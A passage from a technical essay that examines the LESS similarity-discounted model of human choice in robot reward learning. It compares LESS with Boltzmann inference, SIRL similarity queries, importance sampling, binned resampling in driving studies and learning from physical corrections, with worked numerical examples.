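| 1 | 251 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 63 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 63,000 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.001 | 256 million |

With four features, chance has a large effect on the weights, because a trajectory that happens to have six close neighbors gets much less weight than one with two, even if the true density is the same. With ten features, almost every trajectory is similar only to itself, so LESS becomes the Boltzmann model. Widening the kernel doesn't solve this. To reach a total of 251 with ten features and 1,000 trajectories, σ would need to be about 0.53, more than half the range of every feature, so trajectories in clearly different groups would count as alike.

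Real features often vary together, which reduces the number of trajectories needed to estimate the density. On the grid, for example, the average x and average y of an eight-step path always add up to 4. With these two features, the paths therefore lie along a line instead of spreading over a plane, so their density is about as easy to estimate as with one feature.

### Comparing the raw trajectories

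Bobu and colleagues note that a robot can always apply the similarity kernel directly to trajectories instead of features. This avoids the problem of missing features, but the robot still needs a way to determine which differences between trajectories matter.

One path on the grid goes four cells right and then four up to A, another goes four up and then four right to A, and a third goes straight to B. If the robot treats each path as one long list of coordinates, the straight-line distance between the two paths to A is 9.4. The distance between the right-first path to A and the path to B is only 7.7, because they share their first four steps. A kernel wide enough to group the two paths to A therefore rates the right-first path as even more similar to the path to B.

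For an arm, the list of coordinates is much longer. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated arm whose trajectories have 21 waypoints of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers in total. Many of these numbers vary together, and most describe details that a person may not care about. The paper also shows two trajectories in a simpler grid world that both go up and then right. One holds a cup at an angle near a laptop, while the other keeps the cup upright and stays far from the laptop. The two are close as lists of numbers but very different to someone worried about a spill.

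### Asking people which trajectories are alike

SIRL, short for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, has people judge similarity directly. A person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. A neural network then learns to turn each trajectory into a short list of numbers, so that the chosen pair ends up close together and the third trajectory far away. For each answer, training reduces the loss

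max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where A and P are the chosen pair, N is the third trajectory, d is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, and α is a margin. The loss is zero once N is farther from A than P is, by at least α. The training also adds the same loss with A and P swapped.

LESS uses the distance d in its Gaussian kernel, so a robot could use the learned features directly in LESS. This would help with several of the problems above. People's answers would set the relative scale of the features, so the original units would matter less. The list of learned features would also be shorter than the raw trajectory. In SIRL's simulated grid world, the network reduced 19 numbers to six.

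Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL on simulated people who judged similarity by four known features. With 1,000 answers, the numbers SIRL learned predicted those features better than numbers learned without human input or from people's preferences. With only 100 answers on the simulated arm, rewards built on SIRL's features alone were no better than random guesses.

They then asked 10 people 100 similarity questions each about the simulated arm. The learned numbers predicted the true features about twice as well as those from an untrained network (p < 0.0001). The learned numbers also helped a robot learn the preferences of a person whose similarity answers it had not used (p = 0.04).

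This is encouraging, but the researchers had told participants which two features mattered, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The study therefore doesn't show that such questions would reveal a feature the designer had overlooked, which is what LESS needs. Some participants also found it hard to weigh one feature against the other, and some judged the same trajectories differently from different viewpoints.

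The questions also don't determine the bandwidth σ. People find it difficult to say whether two trajectories are similar without a threshold, so Bobu and colleagues ask for comparisons instead. But LESS needs something very close to that threshold to set σ.

It is also unclear whether people treat the trajectories they call similar as one option when they choose. Someone who ignores color when choosing a bus would probably still say that two red buses look more alike than a red and a blue one. If the robot learned color from those answers, it would count red and blue buses as separate options and bring back part of the duplicates problem.

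Later work on robot representations has used similar questions for other purposes. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) defines how well a robot's visual features match a person's by whether they agree on which of two videos is closer to a third. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) trains features on sets of three videos that people rank from best to worst. Rankings are useful for learning a reward, but they don't train the features to separate a left path from an equally good right path. If the learned features place such paths close together, LESS would count them as copies, as it did on the grid when length was the only feature.

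The LESS experiments in Bobu's dissertation still use features that the researchers specified, not learned ones. Her website lists news into 2026, including several projects that combine language with demonstrations or corrections, but no test of LESS with learned features. A direct test would have the same people judge which paths are alike and then choose among them, to check whether their similarity judgments predict their choices.

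## Does LESS help a robot arm learn from real demonstrations?

Bobu and colleagues also tested LESS on a seven-joint JACO arm. Twelve people guided the arm by hand while it carried a mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug near the table, keep it away from a laptop, and keep it away from the person. For each task, the robot used the demonstrations to infer the weights of three features. These were drawn from distances and a sum of squared velocities, which is small when the arm moves slowly and smoothly.

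Later experiments with a JACO arm in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) show how a designer can define such distances. The table feature was the distance from the arm's hand to the table. The laptop feature covered the area within a horizontal distance of 0.3 meters from the laptop, so the arm would avoid passing over the laptop at any height.

Bobu and colleagues tested whether the robot infers the same thing from a demonstration when it compares it with a different sample of alternatives. They tested this kind of robustness because they didn't know the 12 people's true reward weights, and so could not check whether the robot inferred them correctly.

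### Why the sample matters

A robot arm can only approximate the normalizer, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as generally intractable. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) still calls it a key challenge to find a representative set of trajectories for this approximation.

One common way to estimate the normalizer is to sample trajectories at random and average their exponentiated rewards. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) explains that the true normalizer is this average multiplied by the volume of the trajectory space. The volume is the same for every reward function, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The average approaches the correct value as the sample grows, but a small sample can be far off by chance.

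The error can be much larger when β is high. In the mug example, if the person is careful, the wide trajectory's reward is 1 higher than the middle one's. One wide trajectory then adds about 2.7 times as much to the normalizer as a middle one at β = 1, and about 22,026 times as much at β = 10. If the sample contained no wide trajectory at β = 10, the robot would underestimate the normalizer by a factor of thousands and greatly overestimate the probability that the person is careful.

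A sample can also contain too many trajectories of one kind. Suppose the robot draws ten trajectories, each of them direct, middle or wide, and the person demonstrates the middle one. With one trajectory of each kind, that demonstration would leave the robot undecided between "hurry" and "careful". With β = 1 and the version of LESS that counts identical feature vectors, the robot's belief in "careful" becomes:

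| Sample | Boltzmann | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 direct, 3 middle, 2 wide | 0.628 | 0.500 |
| 2 direct, 3 middle, 5 wide | 0.372 | 0.500 |
| 6 direct, 4 middle, 0 wide | 0.766 | 0.731 |

LESS gives the same answer for the first two samples because it counts each kind of trajectory once, but it can't correct for the wide trajectory missing from the last sample. This suggests LESS should be more consistent than the Boltzmann model as long as every sample covers roughly the same range of features.

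### Measuring consistency

Bobu and colleagues drew ten sets of trajectories at each of five sizes: 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. They ran both models on the same demonstrations with every set, which gave each model ten posteriors per size. They then measured how much those posteriors differed, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(θ) ln[P(θ) / Q(θ)]

P and Q are two posteriors, and the sum runs over the candidate reward functions. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by P. It is zero when the posteriors are identical and grows as they differ more.

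For the first two samples in the table, the Boltzmann posteriors have a divergence of

0.628 × ln(0.628/0.372) + 0.372 × ln(0.372/0.628) = 0.13

The LESS posteriors have a divergence of 0. If the probability of "careful" were 0.9 with one sample set and 0.1 with the other, the divergence would be 1.76. Bobu and colleagues add up the divergences between posteriors from different sample sets and call the total KLAggregate. A lower total means that the robot's conclusion depends less on which trajectories it sampled.

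### Learning from one person at a time

In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with 10, 30 and 100 sampled trajectories, but the two did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. The gap between the models depended significantly on the sample size (F(4, 44) = 40.37).

This fits the sampling explanation, since a larger sample gives both models a more stable normalizer. But each model converges to its own answer, so even with very large samples, two robots using different models can each produce consistent results that differ from the other's.

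The result also suggests that LESS is most likely to be worth using for consistency alone when generating each trajectory takes a lot of computation, for example because the robot has to simulate how objects will move. In the laptop task, LESS did not detectably improve consistency when the robot had 300 trajectories. With 100 trajectories, LESS has to compare 4,950 pairs, which takes little computation once the robot knows their features.

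LESS was also more consistent overall in the table task. The results were less clear for keeping the mug away from the person. The gap between the models again depended on sample size (F(4, 44) = 2.85, p < 0.05), but a follow-up test found a difference only at 1,000 trajectories (p < 0.001), and Bobu and colleagues do not say which model was more consistent there.

Bobu suggests that the demonstrations in this task may have been more ambiguous, which would make the reward harder to infer. That might explain why LESS had no clear advantage with small samples, but not why a difference appeared only with the largest sample, where chance should matter least. The study therefore shows a consistency benefit in two of its three tasks.

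A more consistent posterior does not necessarily change what the robot does. In an example that Bobu and colleagues plot, the same reward function is most probable under both models, so a robot that plans using only that function would behave identically under either. The more consistent posterior would matter for a robot that also uses its uncertainty, for instance to decide whether to ask for another demonstration.

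### Pooling all 12 people's demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues then combined the demonstrations of all 12 people for each task, as a robot might to learn what the average user prefers. This reversed the result, with LESS now less consistent than the Boltzmann model. The gap was largest with small samples.

They explain the reversal by how densely trajectories surround each demonstration. A single demonstration may lie in a sparse region of one sample and a crowded region of another, which makes Boltzmann inference unstable. Among 12 demonstrations, at least one is likely to lie in a sparse region, and they argue that such demonstrations dominate Boltzmann inference. The posterior would then be stable as long as the sparse demonstrations support the same reward. Sparse demonstrations can have more influence, as in the earlier mug example with nine copies of the direct trajectory. There, a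 wide demonstration gave a Boltzmann robot odds of 27 to 1 for "careful", while a direct one gave only 2 to 1 for "hurry". But this imbalance arises because the normalizers favor "careful" by the same factor after every demonstration, not because of the density around the particular demonstration.

Sampling error in the normalizers is another possible explanation. The reward of a demonstration does not depend on the sample, so different samples can change the posterior only through the normalizers. Hoegerman and Losey's likelihood for K independent demonstrations contains the normalizer to the power K, so with 12 demonstrations any sampling error in the log odds is 12 times as large as with one.

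Whether that error changes the posterior depends on how confident the robot already is. Suppose every person demonstrates the middle trajectory, and nine of the eleven possible trajectories are direct. Under LESS, each demonstration should leave the odds for "careful" unchanged. Under the Boltzmann model, each should multiply them by 3.7. Now suppose that sampling error changes these factors. In sample A, the factor is 2.7 for the Boltzmann model and 0.905 for LESS. In sample B, it is 5.0 for the Boltzmann model and 1.105 for LESS. A robot that starts undecided reaches these beliefs in "careful":

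| Demonstrations | Model | Sample A | Sample B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boltzmann | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 1 | LESS | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.005 |
| 12 | Boltzmann | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 |
| 12 | LESS | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

With one demonstration, LESS is more consistent, even though neither robot is certain. With 12, the Boltzmann robot is so confident that sampling error hardly affects it. The LESS robot should still be undecided, so the error pushes it to one side or the other. The Boltzmann robot's near-certainty is justified if people follow the Boltzmann model, but if they follow LESS, the robot is consistently overconfident.

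This example reproduces the reversal with 12 identical demonstrations, so the reversal doesn't require a few sparse demonstrations to outweigh the rest. The example would also explain why the gap was largest with small samples, where sampling errors are larger, but it doesn't prove that the same thing happened on the arm. Checking that would require comparing how confident the two models were after the pooled demonstrations.

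Bobu and colleagues say it is unclear whether LESS is also less accurate with pooled demonstrations, or whether the Boltzmann model is better when a robot has enough varied demonstrations. Bobu repeats this caution three years later.

### A robot can be consistent and learn nothing

A robot that ignored every demonstration would score better on KLAggregate than both LESS and the Boltzmann model. Its posterior would equal its initial belief whichever trajectories it sampled, so its KLAggregate would be exactly zero.

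A robot can get close to this by assuming that people choose almost at random. In the example with ten sampled trajectories, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the divergence between the first two Boltzmann posteriors from 0.13 to 0.002. But the robot also learns much less. With one trajectory of each kind in the choice set, a wide demonstration raises its belief in "careful" from 0.50 to only 0.55, compared with 0.88 at β = 1.

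A lower KLAggregate can therefore come from smaller sampling errors, weaker conclusions, or excessive confidence (as in the pooled example). To separate these explanations, a study would need to report how far each model's posterior moved from its prior and how much it varied between samples.

In their poster summarizing the arm study, Bobu and colleagues claim only that LESS increases robustness. In her dissertation, Bobu concludes more broadly that it increases both accuracy and robustness. The evidence for accuracy comes from the grid-world simulations, where LESS did better on average when the simulated people followed LESS. The arm study has no true reward to measure accuracy against.

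### Measuring accuracy with real people

Bobu notes that more realistic studies of human behavior are harder because the true reward is unknown. Hoegerman and Losey avoided this problem by telling 10 people which reward to teach a robot arm. For each set of reward weights, participants first watched the arm perform the ideal movement. They then physically corrected the arm as it followed a different path, and the robot inferred the weights from their corrections.

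This allowed the researchers to measure the error, which is the distance between the true and inferred weights, and the regret, which is the reward the robot lost by planning its movement with the inferred weights. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) also measured the error in the weights, with participants who controlled a seven-joint arm with a joystick.

Hoegerman and Losey compared four ways to handle the normalizer in the Boltzmann model, which were ignoring it, estimating it from a sample, replacing it with its largest term, and using double Metropolis-Hastings. Double Metropolis-Hastings generates an extra trajectory for each reward function it considers so that the normalizers cancel. When the robot treated each correction as building on the previous ones, this method had lower error and regret than the other three (p < 0.001).

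The comparison did not include LESS. A similar study that included it would show whether LESS brings the robot's learned weights closer to those participants intended to teach, which a consistency score cannot measure.

Such a study would still have a weakness as a test of LESS, because people who have just watched the ideal movement can try to copy it and so may never choose among several similar alternatives. Another option is to let people act on their own preferences and have the robot predict their next demonstration of the same task. This doesn't require a known reward, and the earlier demonstrations would make the robot's predictions more accurate only if it had learned something from them.

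## Does reweighting describe people or repair the robot's sampling?

A robot that cannot list every trajectory gets its choice set from a planner, and planners generate some kinds of trajectory more often than others. A driving planner may return mostly trajectories near the center of the lane. If the robot sums their exponentiated rewards without correcting for this, those trajectories make up too much of the normalizer. This bias comes from the planner's settings, and a different planner would produce a different bias. LESS addresses a similar problem with near-copies, which would remain even if the robot could list every trajectory.

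### Three ways to add up a sample

Suppose the planner draws M trajectories, and q(ξ) is the probability that it draws trajectory ξ. The plain average takes the trajectories as they come:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(βR(ξ))

Importance weighting divides each term by q:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(βR(ξ)) / q(ξ)

If the planner draws one trajectory twice as often as another, each draw of it counts half as much. The average therefore approaches the Boltzmann normalizer for any planner that can reach every trajectory, and the model of the person doesn't change. LESS divides by the feature density instead:

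Z ≈ Σ exp(βR(ξ)) / D(ξ)

Take the earlier example with one path on the left of an obstacle and nine identical paths on the right, and suppose the person demonstrates the left path. The table shows the robot's odds for the hypothesis "left" with three planners, using large samples and the version of LESS that counts identical feature vectors:

| Share of samples on the left | Plain average | Importance weights | LESS |
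|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 5.9 | 2.7 |

The plain average depends on the planner. If the planner tries both sides equally often, the average happens to give the same answer as LESS, even though the model has no similarity discount. A designer who got good results from this planner could wrongly credit the ordinary Boltzmann model.

The LESS column is constant because LESS counts each kind of trajectory once, as it did with the uneven samples in the mug example. LESS therefore corrects the planner's bias as a side effect of changing the model of the person. When LESS beats a plain average, either the correction or the new model could be responsible. Only a comparison with importance weights, or with a planner that draws every trajectory equally often, can test the claim about people separately.

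### Correcting for the planner alone

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses importance weights and trains the sampler while the robot learns the reward R. The best sampler would draw trajectories in proportion to exp(βR), since every term in the weighted sum would then have the same value. R is unknown at the start, so the method alternates between improving its estimate of R and adjusting the sampler to that estimate.

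The experiments show how much the sampler can affect performance when the model of the person stays the same. A robot learned from 25 to 30 human demonstrations of placing a dish in a rack. It succeeded every time with the adaptive sampler and never with an earlier Boltzmann-based method that used a fixed sampler. In a second task, pouring almonds into a cup, it succeeded 84.7% of the time with the adaptive sampler and 10% with the earlier method.

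Finn and colleagues also tested what happens without the weights by trying to recover known distributions of a simulated moving point from 40 demonstrations. With the weights, the learned behavior came close to the true mean and variance. Without them, the mean was similar but the variance was much too large.

A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose demonstrations vary around a target with variance v, and the sampler already matches the robot's current estimate of the person's behavior. The sampler then draws good trajectories more often, and the unweighted sum multiplies their share by exp(βR) again. Because the preference for the target is counted twice, the robot can match the demonstrations by learning a preference only half as strong. When it acts on the learned reward, its behavior has variance 2v.

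Importance weights need a sampler that covers all the options. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the estimate of the normalizer is unbiased as long as q is above zero for every trajectory. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) warns that the estimate can still vary enormously if the sampler misses trajectories with high rewards. Suppose the planner in the left-right example draws the left path once in 1,000 tries, and the robot takes 100 samples. The correct Boltzmann odds for "left" are 5.9, but about nine times in ten the robot draws no left path and gets odds of 7.4. If it draws one, that path has a weight of 1,000 and the odds fall to 2.6.

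The robot also needs to know q, which is difficult when a planner searches and discards trajectories by rule. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) solves this for a driving planner by making the planner's final selection random, with known probabilities. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) uses a plain sum over the trajectories its planner keeps. That planner discards redundant low-value states, partly to keep the remaining behaviors diverse. This probably removes some near-copies before the sum, so even a method described as ordinary Boltzmann inference may include part of the discount.

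### Normalizers without a random sample

Some methods avoid random sampling by approximating the normalizer around a single trajectory. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use the Laplace approximation, which treats the probability around a demonstration as a bell curve. If the demonstration lies exactly at a peak of the reward, then

Z ≈ exp(βR(ξ)) × (2π)^(d/2) / √det(A)

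Here d is the number of dimensions of the trajectory, and the matrix A describes how sharply βR falls off around the demonstration. When the peak is broad, A has a small determinant, which makes the normalizer large. So the approximation includes the volume of similar trajectories around the demonstration, as the exact Boltzmann normalizer does.

But this normalizer leaves out every alternative away from the demonstrated route. Dividing exp(βR(ξ)) by it cancels the reward and leaves only the shape of the peak. The robot can learn how tightly a person keeps to a route but not why they preferred it to another. Levine and Koltun consider this useful when people perform well locally, as when a driver takes every turn perfectly on a poor route to the destination.

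The optimum-only estimate keeps just the best trajectory under each hypothesis:

Z ≈ exp(βR(ξ_best))

The number of near-copies then has no effect, but neither does the number of real alternatives. The earlier variant with a second obstacle shows the difference. There, the person wants either to go around the obstacles ("around", ten paths) or to pass between them ("between", one path). After a demonstration of the left path, the odds are:

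| Normalizer | Odds for "left", ten paths | Odds for "around", eleven paths |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| LESS | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Optimum only | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1 |

The Laplace row assumes that the left path is an equally sharp peak under both hypotheses. The optimum-only estimate matches LESS when each hypothesis has one best kind of path. Under "around", passing on the left and passing on the right tie for best. LESS counts them as two options, but the optimum-only estimate counts only one and so overstates the evidence for "around".

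Taken literally, the optimum-only formula also has a trivial solution. If every reward weight is zero, all trajectories are equally good and the demonstration gets the highest possible score, 1. In practice, methods use the best trajectory to decide how to adjust the weights. For example, *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) uses the features of the most likely trajectory in place of the average features the Boltzmann model predicts. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) objects that human driving can be suboptimal or have several optima, and that finding the best long trajectory takes a lot of computation.

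### Equal numbers in every bin

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, brought the idea behind LESS to recorded human driving. Their planner generates trajectories in three steps:

1. It searches for collision-free paths, using simulated forces that push the car away from obstacles and pull it toward the lane center.
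2. It smooths the paths so that a real car could follow them.
3. It finds the fastest feasible speed profile for each path and generates variations around it. When two cars approach the same point, it does this separately for yielding and for going ahead.

The robot then divides the feature space into equal bins and resamples within each bin until all of them hold about the same number of trajectories. Citing Bobu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues explain that an uneven distribution over the features biases the probabilities. After resampling, they use a plain sum with β = 1.

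If a bin holds n trajectories, equalizing the bins has about the same effect as dividing each trajectory's weight by n. This makes redistribution a rough form of LESS that uses a count per bin instead of a Gaussian kernel. Like LESS, it removes the planner's bias toward some features.

However, binning can separate similar paths that lie on either side of a bin edge. In the earlier example with paths at −1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, if bins are half a unit wide and one edge lies at 1.0, the path at 0.9 falls into a different bin from its two neighbors. The four paths then occupy three bins, and the probability of going left is 0.33, compared with 0.49 under LESS with σ = 0.5. Wide bins can group paths that people regard as different. Resampling also cannot fill a bin for which the planner generated no trajectory, and the number of bins grows quickly with the number of features. With ten divisions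 per feature, four features give 10,000 bins and six give a million.

Wu and colleagues used four features for cars driving alone: speed relative to the limit, acceleration along the road, sideways acceleration, and jerk. For cars merging into a roundabout, they added two measures of distance to the other vehicle. They divided each feature by its largest value in the data, which removes the effect of its units.

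### Results on human driving

The researchers trained on 80 trajectories of cars driving alone and tested on 33 others. For merging, they trained on 150 pairs of cars and tested on 83. The mean error is the average distance between the predicted and actual trajectories, and a win is a test case to which one version gives a higher likelihood than the other:

| Driving | Redistribution | Log-likelihood | Mean error (m) | Wins |
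|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Yes | −239.0 | 0.21 | 33 |
| Alone | No | −259.1 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Merging | Yes | −516.0 | 0.072 | 76 |
| Merging | No | −557.3 | 0.067 | 0 |

Redistribution raised the likelihood in both settings. For cars driving alone, it also reduced the mean error and brought all four features of the predicted trajectories closer to those of the real ones. If the spreads Wu and colleagues report are standard deviations across test cases, the 0.05 m reduction in mean error is about 2.9 standard errors, even without accounting for the fact that both versions were tested on the same cases.

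The merging results are weaker. Mean error was 0.005 m higher with redistribution, although Wu and colleagues write that redistribution improved all three kinds of measure. That difference is less than one standard error. It is also smaller than the gap between the two values they report for the redistributed version's mean error, 0.072 m here and 0.066 m in the main comparison. Among the features, only acceleration along the road clearly improved, with its average relative error falling from 0.23 to 0.14. The wins add up to 76 of the 83 test pairs, and Wu and colleagues do not account for the other seven.

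The paper also compares the full method with a Laplace method, an optimum-only method and guided cost learning. For cars driving alone, the best of these three had a log-likelihood of −398.9. The full method beat it by 160 points, and the version without redistribution beat it by 140. For merging, the best competitor scored −595.3, and the version without redistribution kept about half of the full method's advantage. The sampled choice set therefore accounts for much of the method's success. However, the comparison favors Wu and colleagues' method because they calculated every likelihood using trajectories from their own planner.

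### Which trajectories did the score count?

Wu and colleagues score a learned reward by dividing the exponentiated reward of the real trajectory by a sum that includes every sampled trajectory. Changing the sample therefore changes the score even if the reward function stays the same. They say the sample came from their proposed approach, but they don't say whether both versions in the table used the same sample.

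The log-likelihoods appear to be totals over the test cases. If so, the gain for cars driving alone is 20.1/33 = 0.61 per trajectory, which makes each real trajectory about 1.8 times as likely. Redistribution could produce the same gain just by removing 46% of the sampled trajectories, if the samples' average exponentiated reward stayed the same. The sum in the model's denominator would shrink to 54% of its former size. This would raise the log-likelihood by −ln 0.54, or about 0.61 per trajectory, so the robot would appear to predict people much better without having learned anything new.

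A change in the sample could also explain why redistribution won every counted case. A better reward function usually improves some predictions and worsens others, whereas a smaller normalizer improves them all. A large improvement in the reward could also win every case, but because either explanation is possible, the win counts are poor independent evidence that the robot learned a more accurate reward. The lower mean error for cars driving alone is better evidence, because that measure doesn't use the normalizer.

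Another problem with treating the score as a test of LESS is that LESS divides the real trajectory's weight by its density, just as it does for the alternatives. Leaving out the real trajectory's density doesn't change which reward the robot infers, but it changes the probability the model gives that trajectory. If the robot discounted only the alternatives, a driver who chose a very common kind of trajectory would get too high a score.

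Even with a single scoring sample, the experiment couldn't show whether people discount similar trajectories. The planner favors fast speed profiles and lane centers, and neither version used importance weights to correct for this. Redistribution may therefore have helped by correcting the planner's bias, by describing drivers better, or both.

### When the planner is part of the model

Huang and colleagues offer another way to interpret a planner's sample. They assume that a driver imagines several candidate trajectories, judges how each would turn out, and picks one according to the Boltzmann model. The candidates correspond to intentions such as changing lanes or staying in lane. If the planner produces the same candidates that drivers imagine, its uneven sampling reflects the driver's choice set, and a plain sum over the candidates is correct. Importance weights would make the sum account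 for trajectories that the driver never considered. It is hard to establish which trajectories drivers consider, because recordings show only the one they chose.

Later methods do not seem to have adopted redistribution by features. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which generates driving scenarios with varied, humanlike behavior, approximates the normalizer with a limited number of polynomial trajectories. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses importance sampling, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the normalizer as the ordinary integral of exponentiated reward. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* weights each sampled trajectory by its exponentiated reward under the current estimate, relative to the demonstration. This weight comes from splitting the usual exponential into an old part and a change, so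 it does not correct for the sampler or for similarity.

A clearer test would use a planner that samples each trajectory with a known probability q, and would fit three models to the same drivers. The first would use the plain sum, the second would divide each term by q, and the third would divide each term by both q and a density D that is itself corrected for q. All three would predict new trajectories and be scored with the same large sample. If dividing by q produced the whole improvement, the problem was the planner's sampling. If dividing by D improved the predictions further, that would be evidence that drivers treat similar trajectories as one option.

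## Does the discount apply to physical corrections?

The discount matters for a push only if the robot compares that push with several others the person could have made. The method Bajcsy and colleagues introduced for learning from pushes during a task instead compares the trajectory the person seems to want with the one the robot had planned. In that comparison, the robot learns the same thing with LESS as with the Boltzmann model.

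### From a push to a trajectory

A push lasts a moment, but a reward function scores whole trajectories. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore extend the push along the robot's plan, with a formula based on work that Losey and O'Malley published in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017):

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here ξ_r is the planned trajectory and ξ_h is the deformed one. U_h lists the person's force at every time step, which is zero except at the moment of the push. μ sets how far a given force bends the trajectory, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend to neighboring waypoints. Without that matrix, only the pushed waypoint would move, and the arm would jump straight back to its old path.

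The shape of the bend depends on A. Bajcsy and colleagues based A on acceleration, while *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) bases it on velocity. With the velocity version and fixed end points, the displacement decreases linearly on either side of the push.

Suppose the robot plans the direct trajectory from the mug example. The trajectory has five waypoints 0.2 m apart in a straight line, each 0.1 m from the edge of the laptop. The person pushes the middle waypoint 0.2 m away from the laptop. Its two neighbors move 0.1 m, and the end points stay where they are. The average distance from the laptop rises from 0.10 to 0.18 m, and the trajectory's length rises from 0.80 to 0.89 m.

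### From the trajectory to new weights

The robot treats the deformed trajectory as the person's choice. With β = 1, the model is

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The subtracted term represents effort, since bending the trajectory further takes a harder push. The normalizer is an integral over every trajectory the person might have wanted. Losey and colleagues approximate it around the robot's own plan, which gives

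P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

A full Laplace approximation would also include the width of the peak, which accounts for the volume of similar trajectories. This formula omits that factor, so the plan is the only alternative left.

When the reward is a weighted sum, the logarithm of this expression keeps rising as the weights move in the direction of the feature change, so it has no maximum. The researchers add a bell-shaped prior around the robot's initial weights, with variance α. The best estimate then follows a simple rule:

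θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

Φ is the list of a trajectory's features. In the example, suppose α is 25 and the weight on distance from the laptop starts at 0. Losey and colleagues keep the weight on path length fixed in their simulations, so here it stays at −5. The push raises the laptop weight by 25 × 0.08 = 2. If the robot can choose only among the direct, middle and wide trajectories, it keeps the direct one until the laptop weight exceeds 5. Three such pushes bring the weight to 6, so the robot switches to the wide trajectory.

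If the robot also updated the length weight, the first push would change it from −5 to about −2.6, as if the person had become more tolerant of long paths in general. Losey and colleagues call such side effects unintended learning. To reduce them, they update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In one simulation, a person tried to lower a cup, but their noisy corrections also tended to pull it toward their body. The person had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and in 3.56 when it updated only one. But this method can pick the wrong feature. In the laptop example, the length changed by 9 centimeters and the distance from the laptop by 8, so the robot would update the length weight instead of the laptop weight.

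### What else could the person have done?

In Jeon and colleagues' framework, a correction has a much narrower choice set than a demonstration, because it includes only the ways a push can bend the robot's current plan. The options therefore change when the plan does. Every option ends where the plan ends, so, as Jeon and colleagues point out, a correction gives no information about the goal.

A correction also has far fewer dimensions than a demonstration. For a seven-joint arm following a path with 21 waypoints and fixed end points, a demonstration can vary 19 × 7 = 133 numbers, while a push at one moment can vary seven. Having fewer dimensions shrinks the path bonus. In the earlier example of a narrow gap and a route twice as wide, ten independent waypoints gave the wide route a bonus of 10 ln 2 = 6.9 at β = 1. If one sideways displacement determines the whole bend, the wide route has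 only twice as many options, and its bonus is ln 2 = 0.69.

Effort narrows the set further, because the model gives little weight to trajectories far from the plan. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* includes the person's effort in its cost for corrections, whereas its cost for demonstrations depends only on the trajectory.

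Near-copies remain, though. The hand's position has three coordinates, so a seven-joint arm usually has four independent ways to move its joints slightly while the hand stays in place. If the features depend only on the hand's position, all of these variations have the same feature values. This causes a problem when some pushes have more near-copies than others. A joint limit can create that imbalance by removing some near-copies, so a push toward the limit may have few while a push away from it has many.

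How the robot lists the options also matters. A gentle push and a hard push against a joint limit are separate options if the robot lists forces, but a single option if it lists the resulting movements, because neither push moves the joint.

### Five possible pushes

Suppose the arm can swing freely to the side but a joint limit leaves little room to move down. The robot considers five pushes, three of which are nearly identical. Under the hypothesis "laptop", the person gains 10 points for each meter of added distance from the laptop. Under "table", the person gains 10 points for each meter by which the mug comes down. All five pushes take the same effort, and the rewards are relative to the robot's plan:

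| Push | Added distance from laptop (cm) | Drop in height (cm) | Reward, laptop | Reward, table | Soft count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways, gentle | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.76 |
| Sideways, medium | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.90 |
| Sideways, firm | 11 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Down | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Twist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |

The soft counts come from a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 3 centimeters. At β = 1, the Boltzmann normalizer is 10.2 for "laptop" and 6.7 for "table", because "laptop" gives high rewards to all three sideways pushes. After LESS divides each weight by its soft count, the normalizers are 4.9 and 4.8. A robot that starts undecided reaches these odds:

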